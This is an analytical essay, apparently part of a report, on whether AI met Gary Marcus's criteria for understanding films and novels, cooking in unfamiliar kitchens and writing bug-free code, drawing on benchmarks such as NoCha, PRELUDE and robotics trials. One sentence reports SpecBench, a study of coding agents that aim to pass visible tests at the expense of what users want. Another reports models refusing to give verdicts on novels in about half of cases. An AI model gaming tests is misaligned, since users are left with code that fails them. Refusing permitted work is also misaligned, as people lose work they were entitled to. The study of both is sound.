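At the end of 2025, AI did not meet the criterion on either reading. Gemini 2.5 Pro was 20 points behind human viewers on Movie Facts and Fibs. Gemini 3 Flash, which Google released that December, was 21 points behind on the Hollywood films. These systems could often summarize a plot reasonably well, but Marcus asked for an accurate account that includes motives, and many of their mistakes were about motives.

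In December 2026, AI probably meets the criterion on the lenient reading. The models that fell about 20 points short of human viewers are now well behind the best ones. The largest weakness in the film tests was finding and using the right part of the picture, and models have since become much better at that. But this conclusion is an inference from other kinds of video. The case would be strong if GPT-6.2 Astra scored around 82% on the test by Bamman and colleagues. A score below 70% would mean that the progress on other videos hadn't carried over to films.

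AI has not met this criterion on a strict reading, because nobody has publicly shown a system that accurately explains new films, including their twists and silent clues. Even read strictly, it is somewhat easier to meet than the other four, because Marcus did not use the words "reliably" or "arbitrary" in it. A good result on twenty ordinary new releases would probably be enough.

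## Reading a novel and answering questions about it

A novel doesn't require the model to process video, which caused it so much trouble with films. The standard is higher, though, because Marcus included the word "reliably" in this criterion. He also told Musk that the key would be "going beyond the literal text", and referred him to *Rebooting AI* for what he and Davis meant.

### Inferences that no sentence states

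One of their examples in that book is a scene from *Farmer Boy*, a children's novel by Laura Ingalls Wilder. A boy called Almanzo finds a wallet full of money and asks a Mr Thompson whether he has lost one. Mr Thompson jumps, slaps a hand to his pocket and shouts that he has, with $1,500 in it. Wilder doesn't say that he was checking for the wallet, or that he hadn't noticed it was missing until Almanzo spoke. Readers work out both from what they know about pockets, money and panic, and in 2019 Marcus and Davis thought no AI could reliably do the same.

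These inferences don't require any literary training. Marcus and Brundage specified in their own bet that the AI must go beyond the text "in ways that would be clear to ordinary people". A sceptic on Manifold wanted a harder test and suggested asking who the protagonist of Nabokov's *Pale Fire* is. Critics still argue about that novel, so a wrong answer would be hard to identify.

Another commenter on the same market tested chatbots with a joke. A man walks past a mental hospital every day and hears the patients chanting "10" behind a fence. He looks through a hole, a stick pokes him in the eye, and the chant changes to "11". An early version of ChatGPT gave the answer that the numbers were arbitrary. In early 2025, the answer from the Chinese model DeepSeek R1 was that the patients were counting their victims. The joke is old, and R1's training data may have included an explanation of it,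 but the example shows that even a very short text can depend on something unstated.

### Why fitting the book in is not enough

The novels in NoCha, a benchmark described below, average 98,500 words, or about 127,000 tokens. A context window of one million tokens could hold seven of them. But a model gives different weights to different parts of its input as it writes an answer, so even with the whole book in its context window, it can give too little weight to the paragraph it needs.

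Developers used to demonstrate long context windows with a "needle in a haystack" test, which hides one stray sentence in a long document and asks the model to find it. The sentence is easy to spot because it has nothing to do with the text around it. The November 2023 version of OpenAI's GPT-4 Turbo scored 100% on the standard test, but a version from April 2024 scored only 40.2% on NoCha. *Attention Flows* (2026), which compares people's and models' summaries of novels, states that "retrieval is not comprehension".

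Questions about a novel often can't be answered from a single sentence. In an example from NoCha, a character in the fantasy novel *The Tainted Cup* can't work out what kind of portal a "reagents key" opens, because it is actually a cure for a poison. A search for the key will turn up scenes in which people believe it opens something, and these are misleading without the passage that reveals what it is.

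Extra text can also make models less accurate. Karpinska, Thai and colleagues, who built NoCha, gave models the same claims about short stories twice, once with only the relevant story and once with the whole collection. Anthropic's Claude 3 Opus scored as much as 44.5 percentage points lower with the whole collection, while Google's models held up fairly well.

Later models handled longer texts, though not equally well. Epoch AI describes Fiction.liveBench as a benchmark of 36 questions about 30 stories, with each story cut to several lengths that keep the key details. According to The Decoder, OpenAI's o3 scored about as well as Gemini 2.5 Pro in 2025 on texts of up to 128,000 tokens, but at 192,000 o3's score dropped sharply while Gemini's remained stable.

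### NoCha: true and false claims about new novels

Karpinska, Thai and colleagues (2024), in *One Thousand and One Pairs*, recruited people who had recently read new novels and asked them to write pairs of claims, one true and one false, about the same event or character. They collected 1,001 pairs about 67 books, 63 of them published in 2023 or 2024 to limit contamination. The model receives the whole book and one claim at a time. It gets credit for a pair only if it judges both claims correctly, as in the later film benchmark by Zaranis and colleagues, so guessing scores 25%.

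OpenAI's GPT-4o did best, answering 55.8% of pairs correctly, followed by Claude 3 Opus with 49.4% and Gemini 1.5 Pro with 48.1%. Other readers of the same books checked 152 of the individual claims and agreed with the official answer on 97.4% of them.

For 121 of the pairs, annotators also recorded how much of the book a reader needs:

| Evidence needed | Share of pairs | Six commercial models, whole book | GPT-4o, 50 retrieved excerpts |
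|---|---|---|---|
| One or two sentences | 12.4% | 59.8% | 73.3% |
| One longer passage | 39.7% | 47.6% | 45.8% |
| Several parts of the book | 47.9% | 41.6% | 41.4% |

The last column shows results from retrieval, in which a search program picks out passages that share words with the claim and the model sees only those. Retrieval worked well when a sentence or two contained the answer, but that row covers only about 15 pairs. It was much less useful for claims that depend on several parts of the book.

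Some of the mistakes are the kind Marcus had in mind. In Nora Roberts's *Inheritance*, the ghost of the heroine's grandmother plays music to cheer her up and tries to protect her from an evil spirit. Claude 3.5 Sonnet rejected a claim describing the ghost as benevolent because the text "does not explicitly state" it. The model judged 83.5% of false claims correctly but only 55.3% of true ones, as one would expect if it rejected anything the text left implicit.

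A correct verdict didn't always mean the model had understood the book. GPT-4o correctly rejected a claim about who helped a character dispose of a body, but it supported its answer with another character's lie and a quotation that doesn't appear in the novel. Team members who had read the books checked the explanations for correct verdicts and found errors in 21.7% of GPT-4o's.

NoCha scores then rose quickly. In February 2025, Pham, Chang and Iyyer reported in *CLIPPER* that OpenAI's o1-preview led with 67.4%, which they called "far below human performance". The set had grown slightly by then. NoCha's *A Novel Challenge for long-context language models* records 164 extra pairs from 13 more books in November 2024. In August 2025, Yu, Chung and colleagues described the public part of NoCha as "largely conquered". That part contains only a few classics, which models know from training, so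 success on it is much weaker evidence than success on the new novels.

### What a pair score means for "reliably"

Suppose a reader judges each claim correctly with probability *p*, and the two judgements in a pair are independent. The chance of getting the pair right is *p*²:

- a guesser: 0.5² = 0.25, or 25% of pairs
- a reader who is right 90% of the time: 0.9² = 0.81, or 81% of pairs

The same reader can score 90% on single claims and 81% on pairs, so a judge must know which kind of score a benchmark reports. The model o1-preview got 67.4% of pairs right, which corresponds to about 82% of single claims. Humans got 97.4% of single claims right, which corresponds to about 95% of pairs. The fair comparison between o1-preview and humans is therefore 67% with 95% on pairs, or 82% with 97% on single claims.

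The two judgements aren't quite independent. GPT-4o was right on 77.5% of true claims and 75.9% of false ones, which would give it about 59% of pairs if they were. It got 55.8%, because it gave both claims in a pair the same verdict more often than independent judgements would. Pair scoring reveals this habit, since a model that calls every claim true gets half the single claims right but none of the pairs.

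"Reliably" becomes harder still to satisfy if it applies to whole novels. The last column below gives the chance of answering fifteen questions about one book without a mistake, again assuming independence:

| Right on single claims | Right on pairs | Fifteen questions without a mistake |
|---|---|---|
| 75% | 56% | 1% |
| 90% | 81% | 21% |
| 97.4% (human readers) | 95% | 67% |
| 99% | 98% | 86% |

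A user of a system that is 90% accurate would get a wrong answer about once in ten questions, without knowing which one it was. Requiring perfection would be too strict, because even careful human readers would make at least one mistake in one novel out of three. Mistakes tend to cluster in particular books, so flawless results would be somewhat more common than the table suggests. A sensible threshold is the human rate, about 97% on claims like these. Harder questions would need a lower threshold.

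### PRELUDE: does an invented backstory fit?

Yu, Chung and colleagues (2025) designed the questions in *PRELUDE* to keep a model from answering by remembering a summary. They had language models invent 795 short backstories for 40 characters in 13 novels, and people who knew the books well marked each one as consistent with the novel or not. One backstory has Faria, the learned prisoner in *The Count of Monte Cristo*, secretly studying an ancient Indian medical text. The annotators rejected it because Faria never shows any such expertise. No single sentence in the novel rules the backstory out, so a reader has to notice that the expertise is missing from the whole book. In 88% of cases, the evidence came from more than one part of the story.

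Three people who knew the books correctly classified 82% of a sample of 100 backstories, and Gemini 2.5 Pro correctly classified 68.7%. On the full set, Gemini had the best F1 score of any AI system, at 65.1, while people scored 81.7 on their sample. F1 penalises both missed cases and false alarms. The gap was wider when the researchers also checked the reasons, with people giving a correct answer for a valid reason 79% of the time, compared with 51% for the best AI system, OpenAI's Deep Research, which searches the web.

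Yu and colleagues' experiment doesn't really support their conclusion that models are bad at reasoning over long texts, because no model received a whole novel in the main comparisons. Gemini 2.5 Pro relied on what it remembered of the books, and its F1 score fell to 60.7 when the researchers gave it forty retrieved passages. The human participants had chosen books they were familiar with. PRELUDE is good evidence that models have gaps in their memory of famous novels and that retrieved passages don't fill them, but Marcus's criterion allows the AI to read the book.

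The human result also gives a judge a baseline for an AI's score. People missed 18% of the cases, mostly because they were tired or had forgotten a detail, and some of the remaining disagreements were about ambiguities the novelist had left open. An AI that scored 85% on questions this subtle would beat the people it was tested against.

### The newest tests

The clearest sign of progress in 2026 comes from *Narrative World Model* (2026), which compared ways of finding evidence using 176 questions about long-form fiction. With ordinary retrieval, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 and Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro each answered only 17.6% correctly. Given the right chapter, Opus answered all 176 correctly and Gemini 175. Opus had helped vet the questions, so its perfect score partly reflects how they were selected, but Gemini's score doesn't have this bias. The best retrieval method, which keeps a structured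 record of the story, raised Opus's score to 89.8% and Gemini's to 84.1%.

These models could answer nearly every question once they had the right pages. The difficulty was finding those pages, and a system that reads the whole novel doesn't have to rely on a crude search. But one chapter was enough to answer these questions, while nearly half of the annotated NoCha pairs depend on several parts of the book. So the result doesn't show that the models can combine hints from twenty chapters.

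Subtext was harder, at least for the models of 2025. In *Beneath the Surface* (2026), models read an allegory and had to identify the event it stood for. GPT-5 succeeded 61.5% of the time when told to act as a critic, but only 44.8% when told to act as a "deep reader". Such a large change from one instruction is a bad sign for reliability. Claude Sonnet 4.5 managed about 45% in both roles, and Gemini 2.5 Pro about 26%. Decoding an allegory is harder than what Marcus and Brundage ask, since many ordinary readers miss the allegory in *Animal Farm*.

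The result in *MultivationBench* (2026) looks much worse. It asks about characters' motives in stories told with pictures and text, and the best model answered every question correctly for only 0.80% of stories. But an all-or-nothing score falls quickly as the number of questions per story grows, and these questions also require sorting motives into psychologists' categories that most readers have never heard of.

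*Storyline Trees* (2026) lists three other collections, including NovelQA and DetectiveQA, which covers clues, motives and timelines in mysteries. Karpinska and colleagues criticised NovelQA for using novels that are freely available online and for including questions that involve little more than counting, such as how often a character jumped and ran. Scores can be hard to compare even on better collections. *SagaScale* (2026) tests each model only on questions about books that fit its context window, so a model with a small window isn't tested on the longest novels.

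### Why forecasters and Marcus disagree

By December 2024, forecasters on Barnett's Metaculus question put the chance of success before 2030 at 99%. In September 2026, Marcus wrote that, as far as he knew, no AI had succeeded at any of the ten tasks in his bet with Brundage, one of which is reading new novels. *On Progress Toward AGI*, a discussion on Physics Forums, quotes the remark.

These positions are compatible, because the forecasters were predicting what AI would do within five years, while Marcus was describing what it had already done. But the forecasters' confidence and Marcus's doubts also reflect different standards of proof.

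Marcus doesn't accept benchmark scores as proof, though most people would extrapolate from a benchmark that goes from 56% to 67% in under a year. In *Rumors of AGI's arrival have been greatly exaggerated*, Quattrociocchi, Capraro and Marcus object that claims of AGI confuse high scores on benchmarks, which are "often gameable", with flexibility in the real world. In *Hot take on GPT-6 Astra*, Marcus (2026) found the new model impressive but expected it to do best in "verifiable domains". Mathematics and code are verifiable because a computer can check the answer and developers can train on the result. There is no similar check for whether a model has understood why a character in a novel lied to her brother.

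This is a reasonable ground for doubt, but not for treating the task as failed. Marcus and Brundage agreed to judge whether each task is feasible, so the absence of a public success shouldn't count against AI in their bet. The main disagreement is over the acceptable error rate, for which neither Marcus nor the forecasters' question gives an agreed number. A model that answers 95% of questions correctly would satisfy most forecasters, but Marcus could still call it unreliable because of the other 5%.

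### Testing AI on new novels

The film test would work for novels with few changes. The judge would use twenty novels that nobody has reviewed yet and ask open-ended questions, so that a model can't score by guessing as it can on NoCha. At least half of the questions should depend on several chapters, and some should concern things the author never states.

People should write the questions. Pham and colleagues trained a small model on claims that other language models had written from chapter outlines. Its accuracy rose from 27.9% to 76.0% on claims of that kind, but only from 16.5% to 32.2% on NoCha's human-written pairs. The readers who wrote those pairs had asked about details that the outlines left out.

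The markers should also require a reason for each answer, since both NoCha and PRELUDE found models giving right answers for wrong reasons. They should check any quotation against the book. Characters who lie and narrators who turn out to be unreliable deserve special attention, because a model that takes every statement at face value will do well until the twist.

Twenty novels of average length take roughly 130 hours to read at 250 words a minute, so the readers would cost far more than the AI. Paying them would still be cheap, since the whole NoCha dataset cost $3,330 to create. The judge would need the publishers' permission and a model that accepts the text. In 2024, two of Google's models refused to give a verdict in about 48% of cases, probably because of copyright.

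### The verdict on the second criterion

At the end of 2025, AI narrowly missed this criterion on the lenient reading and clearly failed it on the strict one. Models could answer most questions about a new novel, and a judge who cared mainly about plot could reasonably have passed them. But early that year o1-preview had been about 15 percentage points behind human readers on single claims, and later models' success on NoCha's classics doesn't prove that they had closed the gap on new books.

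As of December 2026, AI very probably meets the criterion on the lenient reading. By the middle of the year, two models from different companies could answer almost any question about a chapter they were given, and stronger models have come out since. An agent can also reread a novel as often as necessary. This is an inference, because none of these studies tested GPT-6.2 Astra, Claude Fable 5.2 or Gemini 4 on whole new novels. A score below about 85% of pairs on new books in NoCha would be a good reason to withdraw it.

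On the strict reading, AI still had not met the criterion in December 2026. Nobody had publicly shown a system that answers questions about new novels, including ones about unstated motives and late twists, accurately enough that a reader needn't check the book.

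## Working as a competent cook in any kitchen

The third criterion grew out of a remark by Steve Wozniak. In an interview that Charcoal Design quotes, Wozniak said that "we never will see a robot that makes a cup of coffee, never". Gunz (2026), in *The robot coffee test*, dates the prediction to 2007. Foresight Institute's *AGI Roadmap meeting* later turned it into a procedure. A robot stands at the door of a typical home, whose owner has agreed to the test but has no other connection with it. Before the robot can look for the coffee, it has to knock or ring, explain why it is there and go in when the owner invites it.

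Marcus kept the unfamiliar kitchen from Wozniak's coffee test but made the work much harder. Making coffee takes one appliance, two or three ingredients and no knife, and many kettles switch themselves off. A competent cook has to cut food, control heat and get several things ready at the same time, for many different dishes. That is closer to a test the AI pioneer Nils Nilsson proposed in 2005. Nilsson thought that machines with human-level intelligence should be able to do the jobs that people do for a living. Foresight Institute's *Robo Habilis* compares his test with Wozniak's.

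The version of the criteria published in Fortune (2022) a few days after the letter has "any old random kitchen" instead of "an arbitrary kitchen". The change favours the lenient reading, because it suggests a kitchen drawn at random rather than the worst one an examiner can find.

### One omelette in a stranger's kitchen

A mushroom omelette is about as simple as a cooked meal gets. These are the main stages and what each requires:

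| Stage | Ability it needs |
|---|---|
| Find the pan, knife, eggs and butter | Searching, and remembering which cupboards are already open |
| Open the egg box and the butter | Two hands, and the right force on unfamiliar packaging |
| Crack the eggs and slice the mushrooms | Fine control of a blade and of things that break or change shape |
| Light the hob | Working out an appliance from its knobs and symbols |
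| Judge when the egg has set | Connecting colour and texture with time |
| Keep the heat and any spills under control | Noticing smoke, grease or a pan handle in the way, and reacting quickly |
| Recover from a mistake | Noticing the failure and trying something different |
| Serve, and turn off the hob | Remembering unfinished jobs |

The whole meal easily takes forty steps if you count every grasp, pour and turn of a knob separately. Robots can already do many of these steps one at a time. The difficulty is doing all of them in a row, in a kitchen the robot has never seen, when some mistakes matter little and others ruin the meal or start a fire.

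### From camera images to movement

Most of the robots below run on a vision-language-action model, which is a language model that can interpret images and has been trained further to produce movements. The training examples come largely from teleoperation, in which a person controls the robot remotely while the system records the camera images and the movements. The model learns to predict what the person would do next.

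Black, Brown and colleagues (2025), in *π0.5*, describe one such model from the company Physical Intelligence. The letter π is the usual symbol for a policy, a rule that turns what a robot observes into what it does. The model receives images from up to four cameras, the positions of the robot's joints and an instruction such as "put away the dishes". It first writes the next subtask in words, for example "pick up the plate", and then produces the movements for that subtask:

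π(*a*, *s* | *o*, *g*) = π(*a* | *o*, *s*) × π(*s* | *o*, *g*)

Here *o* is what the robot observes, *g* is the overall instruction, *s* is the subtask and *a* is the movement. The movement depends on the overall instruction only through the subtask. If the model picks the wrong subtask, the robot may smoothly carry out the wrong action.

The model produces movement commands in batches of 50, enough for one second. It starts from random numbers and adjusts them in ten rounds until they form a usable movement, a method called flow matching. Simple controllers then drive the joints to the requested positions. No separate program plans a path or checks for collisions, so the model itself has to keep the arm away from a hot pan. It also has no sense of smell and no thermometer, so it can use only sight and elapsed time to judge whether food is done.

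*π0.7* (2026) describes the company's newer model, which carries out only the first 15 to 25 commands of each batch before it computes new ones. On most of the company's robots, the model can therefore make corrections two or three times a second. It can also use generated pictures of how the scene should look at the end of the current subtask.

### Why a new home is harder than a workstation

At a fixed workstation, the same objects are in the same places, so a movement that worked yesterday will probably work today. *π0.5* (2025), Physical Intelligence's announcement of the model, explains that a home is unpredictable because the robot has to grasp a spoon it has never seen, perhaps from under a pile of plates, and work out where spoons belong in that household.

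Training in many homes helps a robot a great deal when it works in a new one. Black and colleagues trained versions of their model on data from between 3 and 104 locations, then tested them on tidying in mock homes that were new to the robot. Performance generally improved with the number of locations, and the version trained on 104 did about as well as a model whose training had included the test homes. For tidying, training in about a hundred homes seems to remove most of the disadvantage of working in a new one.

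*π0.7* reports success rates that are often above 90% on tasks from the training data but only 60–80% on new tasks, or on familiar tasks with a robot that has never done them. A cook who must work in any kitchen will regularly face both a new room and an appliance that works in a new way.

### What robots have done so far

The main tests differ so much in setting and in the amount of human help that their success rates aren't directly comparable:

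| System | Task and setting | Trials | Result | Human help |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| π0.5, April 2025 | Tidying and dishes in three new homes and in mock rooms | 10 per task | 83–94% of subtasks in two sets of tests | Instructions only |
| π0.6 with added memory, March 2026 | Fetching the items for five recipes in new kitchens | 10 per recipe | Significantly higher success rate than without the memory | Instructions listing where each item was |
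| π0.7, April 2026 | New tasks, including kitchen appliances | Varied | 60–80% | Step-by-step coaching on long tasks |
| SeeLight S1, June 2026 | Heating breakfast in a model apartment | One reported | Served in under 8 minutes | Spoken command |
| Gemini Robotics 2.5, November 2026 | Sorting metal brackets in two car plants | Undisclosed | 96% | None reported |
| Tau Robotics humanoid, November 2026 | Cooking a burger | One video | Finished | Remote operator |

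The π0.5 tests are good evidence that a robot can work in an unfamiliar home, but they didn't include cooking. The tasks were putting dishes in the sink, items in a drawer and clothes in a laundry basket. The scoring also included partial credit, so a robot that moved half the dishes got about half the points.

*MEM* (Torne, Pertsch and colleagues, 2026) tested a task closer to cooking. The researchers gave a Physical Intelligence model a short-term memory of recent images and a long-term memory of written notes, recording details such as which dishes it had already put away. The robot fetched ingredients and cookware for five recipes in kitchens it hadn't seen, with ten attempts per recipe. Its instructions listed where everything was, including which drawer held the potato masher, so it didn't have to search as a visiting cook would.

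With some extra training, the same system could make a grilled cheese sandwich, including flipping it and putting it on a plate. The scoring accepted any cooking time between 30 seconds and three minutes per side, which tests whether the robot keeps track of time but hardly tests whether it can tell when bread is brown. Ten attempts are also too few to establish reliability, since even ten successes would leave a 95% upper bound of 26% on the failure rate.

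A robot can still need step-by-step help with a new appliance. Physical Intelligence's *π0.7* (2026) describes a test with an air fryer, for which the company had collected no demonstrations of cooking a sweet potato. When researchers told π0.7 to load the potato without further guidance, the robot did part of the job after a few false starts but didn't finish. It did much better when a person talked it through each step. The researchers then used the coaching sessions to train the part of the system that chooses subtasks, and the robot could do the job on its own about as well as with live coaching.

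In an early air fryer experiment, half an hour of rewording the instructions raised the model's success rate from 5% to 95%, one of the researchers told a reporter (BusinessGhana, *Physical Intelligence a hot robotics startup says its new robot brain can*). This suggests that the model already had the physical skill, but a competent cook shouldn't need instructions phrased specially for them.

Household contests show similar strengths and weaknesses. The Robot Olympics is a set of chores that includes making a peanut butter sandwich and turning a shirt inside out. In December 2025, Physical Intelligence attempted these chores with a model it had trained further for the individual events. By the following April, π0.7 could nearly match such specialised models without that extra training. According to eWeek's *The Robot Olympics Put Household Chores to the Test*, success on these chores can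 depend on the lighting or on how wet a sponge is.

Google DeepMind's 96% is the highest figure in the table for a complete job, but the job was narrow. Parada announced the model on 10 November in *Gemini Robotics 2.5* (2026). In the trial, a humanoid called Apollo 2 picked metal brackets out of bulk bins and placed them in containers in the order the production line needed them. One model tracked the work while another controlled the arms and hands. The Chinese news site 凤凰网 noted in *DeepMind发布Gemini Robotics 2.5* (2026) that Google had not disclosed the number of trials, their length or the speed of the line.

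Google's laboratory tests on household objects are more relevant to a kitchen, and the success rates were lower. The Chinese technology outlet 智东西 reported in *谷歌端出最强机器人VLA！奔驰车间实测，干活成功率96%* (2026) that the model closed the lid of a toolbox 93% of the time, took a hanging mug down and put it on a table 75% of the time, and swept rubbish into a dustpan 52% of the time. The previous model's rates on these tasks were 0%, 29% and 0%. That is very fast progress, but a 52% success rate at sweeping up is too low for a competent cook.

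The best real cooking trial of 2026 appears in a video that Alexander Koch, the founder of Tau Robotics, posted on 16 November. One of the company's humanoids unpacks the ingredients, cooks a burger, assembles it and tidies up, in a single take shown at four times normal speed. But Koch explained that a remote operator guides the AI at different levels (Edwards, 2026, *Tau Robotics humanoid robot cooks its founder a burger*), so a viewer can't tell which decisions were the robot's. The company also sells humanoid cleaning, initially at $30 an hour, in homes that *Can a humanoid robot clean your house?* (Frandino, 2026) describes as cluttered and unpredictable.

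Shen and Du (2026) report in *China’s first general-purpose humanoid robot undergoes real-home trials* that the SeeLight S1, a wheeled humanoid from the Chinese company GigaAI, picked up bread and heated fried chicken in a microwave. This would not count as cooking under Barnett's rules. GigaAI has put a first batch of 100 robots into household testing, which could eventually provide much better evidence than a demonstration in a model apartment.

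Rodney Brooks, a roboticist who co-founded the company behind the Roomba vacuum, is far less impressed. In September 2026, Marcus quoted him as saying that no deployed humanoid is "even on the same continent as 1% as productive as a human". Brooks also thought they were improving very slowly. He was responding to a forecast of a billion humanoid robots and gave no measurements. He was judging the work humanoids do in practice, so his view doesn't rule out a slow but capable cook. It is consistent with the lack of any public record of robots cooking in customers' own kitchens.

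### Cooking machines bring their own kitchen

Some machines already cook very well. China Daily's *Cooking robots recreate dishes of master chefs as AI perfects recipes* (2026) reports that one in Changsha makes chilli fried pork in just over two minutes, with AI controlling the heat, timing and seasoning. It still doesn't meet Marcus's criterion, because it works with its own equipment and never has to find a pan or work out an unfamiliar hob in someone else's kitchen.

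Such machines still show that heat and timing can be automated when the equipment is known, so the largest unsolved part of the criterion is probably the "arbitrary kitchen" and not the cooking.

### Forty steps in a row

A success rate that sounds high for one step can be hopeless for a meal. If each of *n* steps succeeds with probability *p*, and one failure ruins the meal, the chance of finishing is *p*ⁿ. For forty steps:

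- at 96% per step: 0.96⁴⁰ ≈ 0.20, or one meal in five
- at 99.9% per step: 0.999⁴⁰ ≈ 0.96, or 24 meals in 25

Barnett's limit of one failed dish in a hundred would require a success rate of about 99.975% per step, or one failure in 4,000 steps. By the same calculation, if a meal consists of ten tasks such as loading an air fryer, and the robot succeeds at each 80% of the time, it finishes 11% of its meals.

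This is too pessimistic, because people drop things constantly while cooking and simply pick them up again. Suppose the robot notices a share *r* of its failures in time to try again once, with the same chance of success. Each step then succeeds with probability *p* + (1 − *p*)*rp*. At 96% per attempt, the results for forty steps are:

| Failures the robot can retry | Success per step | Finished meals |
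|---|---|---|
| None | 96% | 20% |
| Half | 97.9% | 43% |
| Three quarters | 98.9% | 64% |
| Nine tenths | 99.5% | 80% |
| All | 99.8% | 94% |

If the robot could retry every failure twice, it would finish 99.7% of its meals without getting better at any movement. Recovering from failures therefore matters at least as much as dexterity. But the robot can't retry every failure. It can't remove excess salt from a sauce, and it won't cook raw chicken for longer if it doesn't notice that the chicken is raw.

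The table also assumes that a second attempt is independent of the first, but a robot that grasps a chopstick at the wrong height may repeat the mistake. Torne and colleagues tested this with chopsticks on a table of unfamiliar height and with fridges that didn't show which side opened. The model without memory kept repeating a failed strategy, while the model with memory learned to switch after a failure. It needed training on human corrections to do so, and a kitchen can produce failures that nobody has thought to correct.

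Retries also take time. Barnett allows at most 130% of a professional's average time, and a robot whose video is sped up fourfold is unlikely to have much time to spare for them.

### Is this a test of hardware?

An AI could be generally intelligent and still fail in the kitchen because nobody had built it good enough hands, just as a chef with both arms in plaster can't cook but is no less intelligent. Marcus would then win this criterion for the wrong reason. This objection has some merit. eWeek pointed out that in the Robot Olympics, a gripper that is too wide will fail with a shirt sleeve no matter how good the model is.

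Karol Hausman and Tobi Springenberg of Physical Intelligence take the opposite view in Sequoia Capital's *Training General Robots for Any Task*, arguing that a lack of intelligence, not hardware, has held robots back. Their company sells that intelligence, but the claim can be tested by having a person operate the same robot remotely. If the person succeeds at a task where the AI fails, the hardware was good enough.

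The burger video suggests that the hardware is adequate for at least one dish with a human helping. Human operators and π0.7 were more evenly matched at folding shirts. Ten expert operators, with an average of 375 hours of practice, folded shirts with a heavy industrial robot that none of them had used for this task. They succeeded 80.6% of the time, and π0.7, which also had no training data for shirts on that robot, succeeded 80% of the time. Better intelligence might not have helped much there, since both probably struggled with the robot's clumsy arms.

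*Can Claude teach me to make coffee*, a post from December 2025, describes the reverse experiment, in which a person tried to make coffee by following instructions from Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5. It reports three mistakes that Claude couldn't recover from without human help, in a job that should take an experienced person about seven minutes. Physical dexterity was certainly not the problem, but this was one informal trial with a model that is now well out of date.

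The better reply to the objection is that coping with a new physical setting is part of general intelligence. Marcus's definition requires flexibility and resourcefulness, and a cook who uses a wooden spoon when there is no spatula shows both. The criterion is unfair only if the robot physically can't do what the kitchen requires. Marcus and Brundage avoided the problem by leaving physical tasks out of their later bet.

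A judge can account for the robot's hardware limits by comparing the AI with a skilled person operating the same robot remotely. The AI would cook one ordinary dish in each of sixty randomly chosen kitchens, with nobody coaching it or taking over, and the operator would then cook the same dishes. If both fail at a dish, the failure is little evidence about the AI, so the judge should report it separately. Sixty kitchens without a failure would support a failure rate below 5%. The judge should also record any dangerous event, such as a hob left on, even if the food is good.

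### The verdict on the third criterion

By the end of 2025, AI had not met this criterion on either reading. Robots could tidy kitchens they had never seen, and specially trained ones could do some difficult chores, but nobody had shown a robot cooking a proper meal without help in an unfamiliar kitchen.

As of December 2026, AI still doesn't meet this criterion on either reading. Success rates of 60–80% on new tasks are too low for a competent cook, and the most convincing meal of the year relied on a human operator. AI is even further from meeting the criterion on the strict reading.

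The lenient verdict could change well before the end of 2029. In the year between π0.5 and π0.7, Physical Intelligence's robots went from putting dishes in the sink to learning to use a new appliance from spoken coaching. The forecast on Barnett's question, which has stood at 26%, allows for such a success. The first serious evidence of one would be uncut videos of robots cooking complete meals in twenty or thirty ordinary homes, with no human operator and every failure included.

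## Writing more than 10,000 lines of bug-free code

The fourth criterion requires AI to "reliably" write bug-free programs of more than 10,000 lines from a description in ordinary language or a conversation with a non-expert. Gluing together existing libraries doesn't count. Marcus used the same words for the coding task in his 2027 bet with Brundage.

### What each part of the wording requires

Ten thousand lines of code would fill about 200 printed pages. Line count is a poor measure of a programming job because good programmers try to write less code, and AI often writes less than people do. In *ProgramBench*, Yang, Lieret and colleagues (2026) had AI rebuild existing programs. Among the attempts that passed at least 75% of the tests, the median length was 1,173 lines, compared with 3,068 for the human originals. An AI that does a 12,000-line job in 7,000 lines shouldn't fail for being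 concise, so a judge should estimate how many lines competent people would write for the same program.

Marcus wrote that the AI could work from a specification "or" with a non-expert user, so success with either is enough. A good specification settles hundreds of details in advance. A non-expert user, such as the owner of a dental practice who wants booking software, may never have thought about what should happen when two receptionists book the same slot at once, so the AI has to notice the problem and ask. Several of the best-known tests give the AI a finished program to copy, which is not part of either option.

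The ban on gluing libraries together is the vaguest part. Nearly all modern software calls libraries for jobs such as encryption or drawing a window. On Manifold, vluzko ignored the ban because its meaning was unclear, and will accept code that uses libraries no more than human programmers normally do. That seems fair, as long as the AI writes all 10,000 lines itself, not counting the libraries.

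### Why tests can't show that code is free of bugs

Suppose a programmer leaves one defect per 1,000 lines. A program of 10,000 lines then contains ten on average. If defects occur independently, the chance that a program has none is e^(−*m*), where *m* is the average number:

| Lines per defect | Average defects in 10,000 lines | Chance of none |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 10 | 0.005% |
| 10,000 | 1 | 37% |
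| 100,000 | 0.1 | 90% |
| 200,000 | 0.05 | 95% |

To deliver a bug-free program 19 times out of 20, the AI could leave only about one defect in every 195,000 lines.

Nobody could confirm by testing that more than 10,000 lines of code are free of bugs. Even a small function that takes two 32-bit numbers has 2⁶⁴ possible inputs, about 18 billion billion. At a billion tests a second, trying them all would take nearly 600 years. Testers therefore try only a sample of inputs. As the computer scientist Edsger Dijkstra pointed out around 1970, this can reveal bugs but can't show that there are none.

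Even large test suites leave parts of a program untested. Yang and colleagues' suites ran 79.7% of the original programs' lines on average, and a line that works for one input can fail for another. Bugs also appear when features that work separately are used together. *SpecBench* (Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues, 2026) used such combinations to study agents that aim to pass the tests at the expense of what the user wanted. The tests the agent could see checked each feature alone, while the held-out tests combined those features as a real user would.

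A failed test doesn't always mean the code has a bug. OpenAI audited 138 tasks that models kept failing in a popular coding benchmark and found serious problems with the tests or task descriptions in 59.4% of them.

### Proving that a program is correct

Formal verification is the only general way to guarantee that a program meets its specification. A programmer writes the specification as a mathematical statement of what the program must do for every possible input. The programmer or an AI then writes a proof that the code satisfies the statement, and a proof assistant checks each step. The proof covers even inputs that no tester would have thought of.

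The guarantee covers only what the specification states. If the specification for a sorting program requires only that the output be in ascending order, a program that always returns an empty list satisfies it. The specification must also require that the output contain exactly the items in the input, each the same number of times. This is easy to overlook even for sorting, and a booking system has thousands of such conditions, many of which depend on what the user wants.

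Programmers have used formal verification on software of about the length Marcus chose. In 2009, researchers in Australia proved the correctness of seL4, an operating system core with about 8,700 lines of C. The proof ran to roughly 200,000 lines and took about 20 person-years, including work on the tools. It also relied on assumptions, including that the hardware behaved as expected.

AI that can write machine-checkable proofs could make this take far less work. But a non-expert can't read a formal specification, so someone still has to check that it describes the right program. The most sensible strict test would accept a program if it came with a checked proof and the user had confirmed, in plain language and with examples, that the specification described the program they wanted.

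### Manifold's substitute: no more bugs than a human

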